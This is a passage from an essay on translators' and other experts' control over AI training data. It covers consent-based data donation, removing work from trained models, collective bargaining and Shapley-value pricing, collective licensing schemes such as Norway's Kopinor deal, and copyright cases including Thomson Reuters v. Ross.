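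3. The authors of an accepted paper decide whether to donate the draft, or the draft and its reviews. Here too the default is no.

A review becomes public only after all three have agreed. This rule is sensible for work with several contributors, because each writer decides about their own text and anyone the text could expose has a veto. In translation, the translator could decide about the draft and the reviser about the corrections. A preference pair made from the draft and the corrections would need consent from both people, and from the client if the document is confidential.

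Each additional permission required reduces the amount of data. Suppose half the reviewers donate their reviews, editors accept a quarter of the papers, and half of those papers' authors agree. Only about 6% of the reviews then become public. What remains may also be unrepresentative. ACL Rolling Review's *New Streamlined and More Comprehensive Peer-review Data Collection Protocol* (2024) acknowledges that the data from the first scheme leaned towards papers with a positive outcome. The organizers therefore started asking authors for permission when they submit a paper, and let them change their minds during the review. Under ACL Rolling Review's *Update to ARR Data Collection License Agreements* (2026), donated data on papers that were not accepted stay confidential for two years, after which the organizers may publish the data.

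Better timing can correct the bias towards accepted papers, but not the bias from who is willing to donate. In translation, the people who can most easily refuse are probably those with the most clients, who may well be the better translators, so a developer who asks permission could end up with worse data. But archives collected without permission are biased too. Euramis, for example, is full of EU legislation and contains little everyday conversation. A developer can fill gaps by commissioning new work, so the risk of bias makes permission more expensive but doesn't show that it is unnecessary.

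The scheme also limits what others may do with the donations. *ARR Data Collection Initiative 2026* (2026), a dataset of donated reviews and papers, is for non-commercial use, and its description states that nobody should use it to pre-train large language models. The description does not mention fine-tuning, which could turn a model into an automatic reviewer. Contributors may now donate their reviews from before and after the authors' reply, which are similar to a translator's draft and its correction. A reviewer who worries about automation would want to know whether the limit covers fine-tuning. Anyone can download the files, so the limit depends largely on users' honesty.

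Reviewers in this scheme know about the use, can refuse it and have some control over its purpose, but they cannot take a donation back. Dycke and colleagues chose this deliberately, because if people could withdraw their consent, the dataset would keep changing and other researchers could not repeat experiments on it. Instead of simply consenting, contributors therefore transfer a licence that they cannot revoke as long as users respect its terms. ACL Rolling Review lets people withdraw consent for future donations, according to its data project's website.

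Asking takes fairly little effort, because the request appears as an optional task in the software that reviewers already use. An agency could add a similar question to its delivery portal. But reviewers do not usually depend on reviewing for their income, and they don't lose work by refusing. A freelancer who gets most of their jobs from one agency might feel less free to refuse, even if the form offered the same choice.

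### Taking work back out of a trained model

Withdrawal is difficult even when a developer wants to cooperate. Removing one person's work from a large model is much harder than deleting a file, because training spreads the effect of each sentence across a huge number of internal values, which also reflect millions of other sentences. The European Writers' Council goes further and says that it is impossible to make a model "unlearn" a work while the system is in use, but this claim is too sweeping, and the Council gives no technical evidence for it.

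The surest way to remove withdrawn text from a model is to retrain the model from scratch without it. For a large language model, this costs about as much as the first training, so hardly any developer would do it for one translator. A cheaper method divides the data among several smaller models and combines their answers, so the developer has to retrain only the model trained on that text. This can work for small systems, but each model learns from less data, which usually makes the combined system less capable.

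Other methods train the model a little further to make the withdrawn text less likely, much as preference training does with a rejected draft. These methods are fast, but they may only hide what the model learned. The model can stop reproducing a sentence and still use the knowledge behind it, and later training sometimes brings the text back. Training too hard against the text can also damage related skills. An output filter is even simpler, but it only blocks certain sentences from reaching the user and removes nothing from the model.

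Removal is easy if the developer has planned for it. An agency can leave a general model unchanged and train a small add-on for each client. If a client or its translators withdraw, the agency removes their influence by deleting the add-on. This works for a company's own translation engine, but not for text already used to train the general model.

Even perfect removal of an expert's work from a model would do little to protect that expert from competition. If a developer erased one translator's sentence about the committee in Brussels, the model would still translate "actuellement" as "currently" because it learned from thousands of other sentences. Removal matters more for confidential text, which a model might repeat, and for people who object to taking part at all.

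In practice, a developer could promise to leave the work out of its next model. This has some value because companies replace their models quickly. But the European Writers' Council says developers carry old data over from one model to the next, and a new model can also learn from translations that an older one wrote, as TranslateGemma did. A withdrawn translation could still influence the new model this way. Outsiders would find this very hard to check, because it is already extremely hard to prove that a particular translation was in the training data, as Yamada notes. A translator who wants a real choice therefore needs it before training starts.

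## The case for collective bargaining and a share of the proceeds

A right to refuse to supply training data does little to protect a freelancer who can't afford to lose an agency's next job. Some writers conclude that experts should organize and bargain as a group instead of being asked for consent one by one. They regard supplying data as work, and think the people who do it should receive a share of the proceeds from the resulting systems.

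The American computer scientist Jaron Lanier was making this argument years before ChatGPT, with translators as a leading example. In an interview with Jewell (2016), *Digital pioneer, Jaron Lanier, on the dangers of “free” online culture*, he said that companies copy human translations from the web millions of times a day to keep machine translation up to date with current events and slang. He thought the technology was useful and objected only that the translators got no money for it. In a radio interview published by KENW (2017), he added that nobody tells the translators their work is being copied.

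In 2018 Lanier and four economists, including Arrieta Ibarra and Goff, turned the idea into a proposal in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* The paper contrasts two attitudes. One treats data as capital, a by-product that belongs to whichever company collects it, and the profits reward entrepreneurs. The other treats data as labour that belongs to the people who produce it, and pay encourages them to produce more and better data. The team argued that free data are often poor because companies avoid paying the people with the most expertise and have less knowledgeable people label the experts' work instead.

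Developers have since started paying experts through firms like Mercor, which supports the claim that good professional data cost money. But these experts have individual contracts at rates the firm can cut. The team thought that data workers would also need a union, because one dominant buyer can hold prices down, a situation called monopsony. It cited experiments on Amazon's task platform Mechanical Turk, where people supplied almost as much work when the pay was lower. Those experiments involved small online tasks, and a translator who works with several agencies may be in a better position.

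In an extract from their book *Radical Markets*, Posner and Weyl argue that one person cannot credibly threaten to withdraw their data. A data union could bargain for its members, certify the quality of their work and help them develop their careers. If members accessed companies' services through the union's platform, the union could cut off the supply of data during a strike.

This plan suits social media better than translation. Posner and Weyl were thinking of Facebook users, who supply new data every day and also see the advertisements, so a strike would deprive Facebook of both data and income. Translators can withhold only future work, because their past work is already in their clients' databases. A strike may not matter for years to a developer that already has a large archive.

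### Why one translator has little bargaining power

In *The Future of Work*, Lanier suggests pricing a person's data by how much worse the translation would be without them. This works badly when people's data overlap. Suppose translators A and B have translated much the same material, and a developer values their data at 60, whether it has one set or both. Translator C has separate data that add 30, so all three sets together are worth 90.

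If only A or only B withdraws, the developer loses nothing, because it still has the other's data. If both withdraw, it loses 60. Lanier's test therefore gives C 30 and the other two nothing, although their data provide two thirds of the value. The test also describes A's bargaining position fairly well, since the developer can refuse to pay A and use B's data instead.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley, handles the overlap differently. It is the average amount a contributor adds on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could join.

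| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

- φᵢ is the Shapley value of contributor i, and n is the number of contributors.
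- S is a group of contributors that does not include i, and |S| is its size. The sum runs over all such groups, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the value of the group's data to the developer, and v(S ∪ {i}) is the value once i has joined.
- The fraction in square brackets is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For A, the empty group contributes 1/3 × 60 = 20 and the group containing only C contributes 1/6 × 60 = 10. Groups that include B contribute nothing, so A's total is 30.

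These figures come from a rule for dividing money and don't predict what a developer would pay. They also give the translators the full 90, although the data earn nothing until somebody builds a model. If the developer counts as a fourth participant, without whom the data have no value, the same formula gives the developer 55, A and B 10 each, and C 15.

Economists sometimes use such figures as a rough model of bargaining. If A and B organize and negotiate as one, the pair gets 30, or 15 each, while C still gets 15 and the developer's share falls to 45. The entire gain goes to A and B, who could replace each other. C has no financial reason to join them, much as a translator into Irish may do well enough alone.

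But the gain depends on nearly everyone joining the union. If a translator D has the same data as A and B, and nobody organizes, all three get 5 each. If A and B form a union and D stays out, A and B still get 5 each, while D gets 10. A union of English-German translators would face thousands of potential outsiders, as well as old archives that can be used without anyone's cooperation.

### What data valuation can measure

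An exact Shapley calculation requires the value of every possible group of contributors. Three contributors form eight groups, counting the empty one, but thirty form more than a billion, and in principle the developer would have to train a model for each. Researchers therefore use approximations. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues hoped to use influence functions, which estimate how a trained model's predictions would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Researchers have since applied these functions to language models with tens of billions of parameters. Newer methods avoid retraining by adding up each example's effect during a single training run.

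These methods can help a developer find mislabelled data or see which examples probably affected an answer, but they are much less reliable as a basis for paying people. Hardly anyone can afford to check the estimates for a large model by retraining it without the work in question. An influence score for one of many near-identical translations can be close to zero, which is the same problem as with A and B. The result also depends on the test, since a specialist's translations of safety notices may add nothing to a model's score on everyday conversation. The developer also holds the model and the data, so the translator has to trust its figures.

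Comparing whole groups of works is more practical. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) tested Norwegian models trained with and without protected works, to help inform a compensation scheme. Books and newspapers tended to improve the models, while fiction seemed to make them worse. A scheme that paid strictly by measured benefit might therefore give novelists and their translators nothing. Few authors' organizations would accept that, so any real scheme will probably rely partly on negotiated shares.

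### Who would pay, and on what evidence

In collective licensing, a collecting society sells permission on behalf of many rights holders and divides the income among them. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) offers a voluntary licence of this kind for training, fine-tuning and retrieval, where a model looks up texts while answering. CLA sends interested authors to ALCS, the writers' society, which accepts translators as members. At a UK parliamentary hearing, CLA's Serena Dederding said that direct deals tend to be between larger AI developers and larger publishers, and that many creators cannot yet reach this market.

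CLA first planned to launch the British licence in the third quarter of 2025, but the publishers' society did not invite publishers to opt in until 2026, according to the Australian Copyright Agency. CLA says collective licensing cannot take account of who owns each extract, so the money is shared among all the relevant rights holders.

A data trust would hold the data itself and license it on the contributors' behalf. Yamada proposes such trusts for translation memories and post-edits, modelled on the societies that collect royalties for musicians. Moorkens and Lewis suggest a similar shared resource because producers and users of translation both need reliable multilingual information. A trust would have difficulty getting the data, since agencies and clients usually own the translation memories and have little reason to hand them over and then be charged for using them.

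A levy does not require negotiating with each developer. In 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence with similar effects, according to *Generative AI copyright licensing* (2025) by the IP Helpdesk, an EU advice service. Developers could train on any work they had accessed lawfully, and rights holders could not opt out. In return, developers would pay a share of revenue once they commercialized the tool. In Germany's copyright debate, Senftleben examines routes to a basic AI payment for creators in *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative* (2026), but sees a clear trend towards individual licences instead. EU law encourages that trend by letting rights holders opt out and then sell their permission.

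A union clause puts the terms into the contract for the work itself, so it can reach people who do not own the copyright.

| Design | Who pays | Who receives the money | Evidence used to divide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective licence | Developers that buy the licence | Authors and publishers, usually through their societies | Lists of works, surveys and agreed shares |
| Data trust | Companies that use the pooled data | People or firms that contributed data | Records of who supplied which files |
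| Levy or compulsory licence | Developers, often from revenue | Rights holders or creators as a group | Statistics or a formula set by law |
| Union clause | The employer or client | Workers under the contract | Job records |

Collective licences, compulsory licences and data trusts may all fail to give commercial translators a share of the proceeds. If a translator has assigned the copyright, a scheme for rights holders pays the client or agency. A levy could pay translators regardless of ownership, but only if lawmakers designed it to.

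### Norway pays newspapers for training

Norway has gone furthest in putting a collective training licence into practice. Kopinor, a collecting society, signed one with the country's National Library on 19 December 2025. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) sets a fee of NOK 45 million (roughly €4 million) for 2026, rising with consumer prices after that. The library may train Norwegian language models on newspaper text more than a year old. The agreement excludes photographs and magazines, and nobody may use it to build a model that delivers news services.

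The agreement pays rights holders collectively and lets them exclude their works from future training, but models the library has already shared remain in use. If Norway's industrial property office approves Kopinor for the purpose, the licence also covers works by people Kopinor does not represent. The library can seek new terms or end the agreement if exclusions leave it with an unrepresentative collection. Newspapers that withdraw together could therefore disrupt the deal, but would also risk their own payments.

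In August 2026 the library released the first models trained on the newspapers, for free use by public bodies and private companies, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*. Kopinor distributed the money in September as part of a record NOK 263 million payout, according to Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere*.

The deal does little for translators so far. Kopinor signed for 23 organizations, including the Norwegian Association of Literary Translators, but the AI money is for newspaper articles. A similar agreement on books would matter more to translators. Kopinor's annual report, *Årsmelding 2025* (2026), describes talks on books as continuing into 2026, while the managing director writes in the foreword that the two sides had agreed on terms. In October, Kopinor accused the government of abruptly halting the language-model project in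 *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), an article addressed to the culture minister.

Norway's experience shows that a society can negotiate a price for training, collect the money and pass it on within a year. It is weaker evidence about commercial developers, because the government provided the money and could withdraw its support.

### Union agreements in Hollywood

The contract that ended the Hollywood writers' strike in 2023 did more to protect writers' pay and working conditions than to control the use of their scripts as AI training data. Studios could not treat AI text as source material in order to pay a writer less, or require writers to use AI. The studios did not agree to pay for training, and the Writers Guild of America only reserved the right to argue that training AI on members' scripts broke the contract or the law.

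The same year, the performers' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a contract that required studios to get a performer's consent before creating a digital replica of them. If a studio used the replica instead of the performer in the production it had hired them for, it had to pay for the days they would have worked in person. The contract did not set a fee for training general models on recorded performances.

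Unlike a studio that copies someone's face, a client cannot tell whose sentences improved a translation, so a translators' clause would have to tie payment to the job. For example, a client could pay 5% extra for permission to train on the files. A translator who charges €0.10 a word and translates 300,000 words a year under such contracts would receive an extra €1,500 a year. A revenue share would require an estimate of what each sentence added to the model, but this surcharge would not.

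Bargaining for such a clause faces a legal obstacle because most translators are freelancers, and self-employed people who agree on prices can break competition law. Posner and Weyl note that their data union would need the legal form of a labour union to avoid this. The European Commission said in 2022 that it would not intervene against certain collective agreements by self-employed people who work alone, including some who face a much larger client. Translators' associations in the EU therefore have more room to negotiate than they might assume.

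### Open models and fees

Yamada's distinction between open and proprietary models is reasonable, because an open model gives something back to translators and their communities. But a translator still loses income if a client replaces them with an open model, so openness may be a reason to lower the fee but not to eliminate it.

Openness also affects how the payment should work. A proprietary developer has revenue to share, but an open model may earn its developer nothing while other companies build profitable products on it. For open models, a fee paid at training is therefore simpler than a royalty. Norway's agreement uses such a fee, and the National Library of Norway releases its models under an adapted version of Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, that adds restrictions on use. Under the Indian proposal, a developer that gave its model away might owe nothing, so there might be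 no payment unless the companies that built products on the model had to pay.

### Does AI text make human data more valuable?

Yamada argues that translators have gained some bargaining power because human text becomes more valuable as AI text fills the web. Yamada bases this argument on an experiment published in 2024 by Shumailov and colleagues, who trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before it. Rare words and unusual cases disappeared first, and the models got steadily worse. The team called this decline model collapse.

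Later work made the danger look more manageable. Other researchers found that collapse resulted from replacing the human text in each round. When they kept it and added the AI text, quality stayed roughly stable. Selecting only the best AI text, as Google did for TranslateGemma, helped further. But some theoretical work finds that even a small share of poor synthetic data can limit what a model gains from more data. Developers have good reason to filter AI text, but they may not need to buy large amounts of new human text.

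This weakens Yamada's point about bargaining power. The main protection against model collapse is to keep old human text, and developers already have plenty of it. New human work is still valuable for things the old text cannot contain, such as new products, laws and slang. In 2016, Lanier made the same point about daily updates, and that point does not depend on model collapse.

### Small payments, middlemen and synthetic data

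Critics say the payments would be trivial, and income from ordinary copying suggests that they would be small for most people. *September 2026 distribution* (ALCS, 2026) reports that 31,569 writers shared £12.4 million, an average of £393, but 60.6% of them received between £10 and £100. In Norway, the literary translators' association received NOK 4.0 million from Kopinor in 2025, or 1.4% of Kopinor's payments to member organizations. The same share of a NOK 45 million training fee would be about NOK 620,000, or roughly NOK 1,550 each for 400 translators.

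Individual deals can pay more per work. One HarperCollins author reported an offer of $2,500 to license a book for three years (Peters, 2024, *HarperCollins is asking authors to license their books for AI training*), and Anthropic's settlement over pirated books came to about $3,000 a title. But an offer for a book that a publisher chose to license is a poor guide to the price of a manual. Supporters of collective bargaining can answer that small payments still establish a right to be paid, and that a group can negotiate limits on use. In a survey reported in *With a collective licence, UK authors get a slice* (The Express Tribune, 2025), 81% of writers supported a collective licence that would pay them. But none of this replaces lost work, so a translator who has lost half their clients needs something other than a licence fee.

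The objection that intermediaries would keep the money is weaker if it refers to administrative costs. Kopinor spent 10.4% of its income on running costs in 2025 and passed on the rest. How that money is divided matters more. The Norwegian publishers' association received NOK 89.4 million that year, about 31% of the payments to member organizations. Where the society could not identify individual recipients, it relied on surveys and agreements between its members, and each association then divided its own share. A translators' association therefore needs a strong position in negotiations with other members as well as with developers.

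In *Licensing works for AI*, Still (2026) asks whether Nordic collecting societies comply with EU rules when they sell licences for uses that the law already permits. If a developer can train lawfully for free, a society has much less to sell. Litigation can sometimes get developers to negotiate. According to Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026), the German music society GEMA brought a test case to encourage licensing talks.

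Synthetic data are the most serious threat to a union's bargaining power. Like translator D in the worked example, they give a developer an alternative if A and B ask for too much. The threat is greatest for general translation between widely spoken languages. A levy on all AI revenue would prevent developers from avoiding payment by switching to synthetic data, but it would also weaken the link between what people contribute and what they receive.

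Translators have more leverage when their corrections are harder to replace, such as those involving SAP's terminology or Amazon's Hindi style. Yamada thinks union-style organizing works best when translators deal with agencies. This seems right, because an agency knows who its translators are and will need them again next week, while a developer that collected their work from the web may not need their cooperation or even need to know who they are.

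## What contracts and copyright law let an expert refuse

Most freelance translators start with a legal right to keep their work out of training, because copyright arises as soon as they write a translation. They could bargain more easily if they each still held that right when a developer wanted the text, but by then it usually belongs to an agency or a client. Annotators and graders tend to start with fewer rights, since copyright covers very little of what they produce.

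### The layers of rights in a translation

Copyright law treats a translation as a derivative work, a new work based on an earlier one. Moorkens and Lewis (2019), in *Copyright and the re-use of translation as data*, trace this rule to the Berne Convention of 1886, the main international copyright treaty. The author of the original decides who may translate it, and the translator owns the rights to the translation's wording. A client who only pays for the work gets whatever rights the contract transfers.

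Suppose a Polish publisher commissions a translation of a French surgery textbook. Unless an exception applies, a developer who wants to copy the Polish text needs permission from both the French author and the translator. Woloszyk (2018), in *IPR translation puzzles*, adds that storing the French sentences in a translation memory generally requires the author's permission too. The EU institutions avoid this complication because they write most of the originals themselves, so they hold the rights to both texts once the translator has signed over the translation.

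### How translators lose their layer

In Britain, according to the Institute of Translation and Interpreting and the Chartered Institute of Linguists, the employer normally owns what a staff translator writes, while a freelancer keeps the copyright unless the contract assigns it to the client. Under British law, that assignment must be in writing and signed. A freelancer whose only contract is an email requesting the translation therefore probably still owns the copyright, and the client has an implied licence to use the translation for the purpose of the job.

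In 1998 an English court ruled on the scope of such a licence. The broadcaster Robin Ray had catalogued classical recordings for the radio station Classic FM under a contract that did not mention copyright. The court held that Ray owned the catalogue and that the station could use it for its British broadcasts but not license it to stations abroad. A translator without a written assignment could similarly argue that a licence to publish a manual doesn't include training an AI system on it.

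Under US law, the hiring party counts as the author of a "work made for hire" from the start, so the person who wrote the text never owns the copyright. The rule covers employees, and it also covers freelancers in nine categories of commissioned work if both sides sign an agreement saying so. The categories include translations, tests, and answer material for tests. The last two may well cover some of the tasks and answer keys that experts write for AI developers. An author who assigns a copyright can usually take it back after 35 years, but the writer of a work made for hire can't.

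Germany and France protect authors better against broad or vague contracts. German authors can only grant rights of use, and if a contract doesn't list the uses, courts limit those rights to what the contract's purpose requires. French contracts must name each right transferred and define its extent and purpose. A translator with an old contract in either country can reasonably argue that it doesn't cover AI training. But a client with lawful access to the text can still try to rely on the EU's text and data mining exception, which doesn't require a contract.

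### What a typical agency contract leaves

In the invented contract below, a freelancer living in Britain translates a pump manual from German. The contract is of the kind Yamada describes, in which the freelancer routinely gives up control of the translation and its later reuse. It doesn't mention AI.

| Clause | What the freelancer can no longer refuse | What the freelancer can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
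| All rights in the translation pass to the agency on payment | Training by the agency, its client or anyone they license | Any use beyond the implied licence, until the agency pays |
| The translator delivers a translation memory for the job | Handing over the sentence pairs from this manual | Handing over a personal memory built on other jobs |
| The translator waives moral rights | Publication without credit | Nothing further under this clause |
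| The translator keeps client material confidential | The agency's demand not to show the files to others | A developer's request to buy the files |
| The terms apply to every job the translator accepts | The same terms on jobs already accepted | The next job |

The freelancer can no longer reserve the manual against text and data mining, because only a rights holder can do that. Two useful options remain. The freelancer can withhold the personal translation memory, which may contain ten years of terminology and is worth more to a developer than one manual. The freelancer can also turn down the next job or ask for different terms, if the market for the language allows it.

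The transfer also makes reuse cheap. Moorkens and Lewis point out that a translation may be expensive the first time, but reusing it costs very little when the translator has no rights in those later uses.

### Who owns a translation memory

A translation memory has no single owner by nature. The original authors own the source sentences, and the translators, or whoever acquired their rights, own the translated ones. The collection as a whole is separate property, as Woloszyk notes, and the rules for it differ between the EU and the United States.

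The EU gives whoever organizes and finances a database a special right over it, even if it contains nothing original. ITI and CIOL describe the British version, which requires a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the data. For 15 years, the owner can stop others from extracting a substantial part of the database, and a substantial new investment restarts the period. The United States has no such right, and its copyright law protects a database only if someone selected or arranged the contents in an original way. That is hard to claim for software that stores every sentence a translator types.

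The database right usually favours the agency, because the agency pays for the collection. But in a 2004 case about horse-racing fixtures, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that money spent on creating data does not count towards this right. An agency that spent €1 million on translations might therefore have to show that it also invested substantially in collecting, aligning or checking them. A freelancer who has spent years cleaning up a personal translation memory could own the database right in it but still be unable to license it, because clients own most of the sentences.

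In practice, contracts and physical control of the data settle most of these questions. An agency that has the file and the translators' copyright assignments can train its own engine without relying on the database right. It needs that right only to stop an outsider who has obtained a copy.

### The default rules in Japan, the EU, the US and Britain

If a developer has no contract with the expert, what it may do depends on the country's copyright exceptions.

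| Place | Default for commercial training | Opt-out for rights holders | Disclosure of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Allowed if the purpose is not to enjoy the work, unless it unreasonably harms the rights holder | None | No duty |
| EU | Allowed on lawfully accessed works | Yes, by reserving the work | Public summary for general-purpose models |
| United States | Depends on fair use, decided case by case | None in statute | No general federal duty, but a California law requires a summary |
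| Britain | Copying needs permission | Not needed | No specific duty |

Japan's Article 30-4 also limits the use to what its purpose needs. Yamada, writing in 2026, calls the Japanese system "especially extractive" compared with the others. But the condition about unreasonable harm has some force. The Japanese government's examples of such harm include imitating one creator's style and copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. A company that sells aligned translations as training data can therefore object to free copying more easily than the translators who wrote them.

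The EU's exception for commercial text and data mining, set out in a 2019 directive, overrides the database right as well as copyright, but only for people with lawful access. An outsider who obtains an agency's unpublished translation memory without permission can't rely on the exception. Rights holders can also opt out. The directive mentions machine-readable notices as a way to do this for works online, and contracts or unilateral declarations for unpublished files. Translators who still own their work can therefore opt out in their contracts.

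The EU's AI Act also requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, but only for general-purpose models. An agency that trains an engine just for translation therefore probably has nothing to publish. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, developers must list the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, but not individual works. A freelancer could learn from the summary that a developer collected text from an EU website, but not whether that text included a particular translation. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, while models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission is also reviewing the 2019 directive, but the opt-out remains the rule for now.

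The British government proposed something close to the EU rule in December 2024, and the joint response by ITI and CIOL addressed that plan. In March 2026 the government dropped its preference for the plan without adopting another. British law therefore still has a mining exception only for non-commercial research, but this restriction applies only to copying in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled against the picture agency Getty Images, holding that an image model trained abroad was not itself an illegal copy because it did not store the pictures. A developer can thus avoid much of the British restriction by training elsewhere.

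US courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds a new purpose or character
- the nature of the original, since creative works get more protection than factual ones
- how much of the work the user took
- the effect on the market for the work or its value

A US translator who still owns the copyright can therefore refuse permission, but will learn only from a lawsuit whether the developer needed it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training data. Like the EU summary, this description doesn't have to identify individual works.

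### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The US case closest to professional work concerns lawyers' editorial work. Editors at Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. The startup Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from the opinions themselves.

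In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how a contractor, LegalEase, produced Ross's training data. LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions. The memo writers labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant, which gave Ross at least 100,000 graded answers. They based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, a summary of the appeal by the law firm Stevens & Lee, reports Thomson Reuters' argument that Ross went through LegalEase after being refused a licence.

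Judge Stephanos Bibas largely left the dispute to a jury in 2023, but in February 2025 he ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, the ABA Journal reported. Ross had argued that the headnotes were too close to the judicial opinions, which nobody owns, to be protected by copyright. Bibas compared the editor to a sculptor who chooses what to cut away from a block of marble. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), even a headnote that copied part of an opinion word for word qualified for copyright, because choosing that part took some creativity.

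Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defence. He found that the nature of the headnotes and the amount taken favoured Ross, since users never saw the headnotes, but that the purpose of the use and its market effect favoured Thomson Reuters and outweighed the other factors. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, another law firm, explains that Bibas counted as market harm both the threat to Westlaw's business and the loss of possible income from licensing the headnotes as training data.

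The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. It was the first US appeals court to decide a fair use defence of AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The judges accepted that training was an intermediate step, but Ross had taken it to build a competing research service. They called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

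Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had "asked the wrong question" throughout, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The court refused on 2 December. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* that Ross will now ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Supreme Court grants only a small fraction of such petitions.

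The decision supports translators' claim to authorship. If an editor who must stay close to a judge's words is creative enough to be an author, a translator who must choose every word in another language should usually be one too. The reasoning on competition would also apply to an agency that trained a translation engine on a rival's translation memories and sold the output to the same clients.

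The ruling's implications for chatbots are less clear. Ross's system only found existing passages and wrote nothing new. The court stressed this difference, but lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test how far its reasoning reaches, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a lobby group, takes the rights holders' side in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. A developer can still point to a general model's many other uses, as Meta did with Llama, but this helps less if the developer sells the model specifically for translation.

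The right to refuse belonged to Thomson Reuters, and the editors who wrote the headnotes were not parties to the case. The company has also used the headnotes to train an AI search tool, WestSearch Plus. So the strongest US ruling for professional work protects a publisher from its competitor but gives the editors no say over either company's training.

### The cases about books

Bartz v. Anthropic led to a large payment mainly because Anthropic had pirated books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train its Claude models on books as a fair use, and could buy and scan printed books to do so, but that keeping millions of pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over roughly 480,000 books. The settlement covers past conduct and doesn't license future training.

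Only some translators can qualify. The book had to be on the settlement's list, which required an ISBN or a similar number and timely registration with the US Copyright Office. The claimant also had to own the right to reproduce the book or have a financial stake in it, such as royalties. A literary translator who kept the copyright in a registered US edition could therefore share in the payment. Translators who sold all rights for a flat fee or translated an unregistered manual would normally get nothing. Eligible writers may also have to share the payment with a publisher. ALTA co-signed a statement urging publishers to give up their settlement claims on long out-of-print books in favour of the authors.

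Kadrey v. Meta is more important for the question of market harm. Judge Chhabria, who ruled for Meta, considered three ways in which training could hurt the authors' sales:

- Llama might reproduce their books. But Meta's tests could not get it to produce more than about 50 words from any of them.
- The authors might lose licence fees for training. Chhabria refused to count these, because whether developers owe such fees is the very question a fair use case has to answer.
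- The model might flood the market with competing works, which lawyers call market dilution. Chhabria thought this could often defeat a fair use defence, though it failed here for lack of evidence.

Chhabria disagreed with Bibas about lost licence fees and with Alsup about dilution. The dilution theory was still unsettled in September 2026, according to Law360's *IP Notebook*.

The theory fits translators' experience better than most authors', but the legal test concerns the market for the copyrighted work. A commercial translator loses the job of translating the next manual, and that translation would be a different work that doesn't exist yet. A literary translation can sell for decades, so a cheap AI translation of the same novel could more plausibly damage its market.

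Literary translators are now pursuing this argument in the authors' class action against OpenAI and Microsoft. ALTA and 11 other organizations, including the National Writers Union and the Dramatists Guild, argue in a brief that market harm extends beyond book authors and that AI could turn translators into editors of machine output. ALTA's executive director compares this to asking Jimi Hendrix to clean up an AI cover of "All Along the Watchtower" instead of recording a new version. A supporting brief can't prove how many sales or contracts translators have lost, which is the kind of evidence Chhabria found missing.

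### Why copyright protects sentences but not judgment

Copyright protects the particular way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself, so it does not cover a translator's style, terminology or knowledge of a field. Without that limit, the first person to translate "actuellement" as "currently" could stop every later translator from doing so. A developer may therefore train a model to learn all three, provided it copies the text lawfully during training.

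Under a US doctrine called merger, copyright doesn't protect a sentence's wording when there are only a few ways to express the idea. "The committee is currently meeting in Brussels" is probably an example, since almost any competent translator would write something similar. Longer or more inventive sentences are more likely to be protected. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2009 that even an 11-word extract can be protected if it reflects its author's own creative choices.

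Merger was also disputed in the Ross case. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got the doctrine wrong. This concern is reasonable because a headnote has to state a rule of law accurately and briefly, which limits the ways to write it. But accepting the argument might also have weakened the protection of technical translations.

The limits matter even more for the kinds of work that provide an alignment signal:

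- **Corrections.** Changing "actually" to "currently" is a valuable training signal but too small to own. A post-editor may have copyright in the finished text if the changes are substantial enough. Woloszyk points to the resulting paradox: the better the machine draft, the less there is to change, and the less likely the result is to be protected.
- **Ratings and error marks.** An annotator who marks a major mistranslation and a minor fluency error has made a judgment but written almost nothing. Copyright in a collection of ratings is possible, but it will often belong to whoever designed the collection or paid for it.
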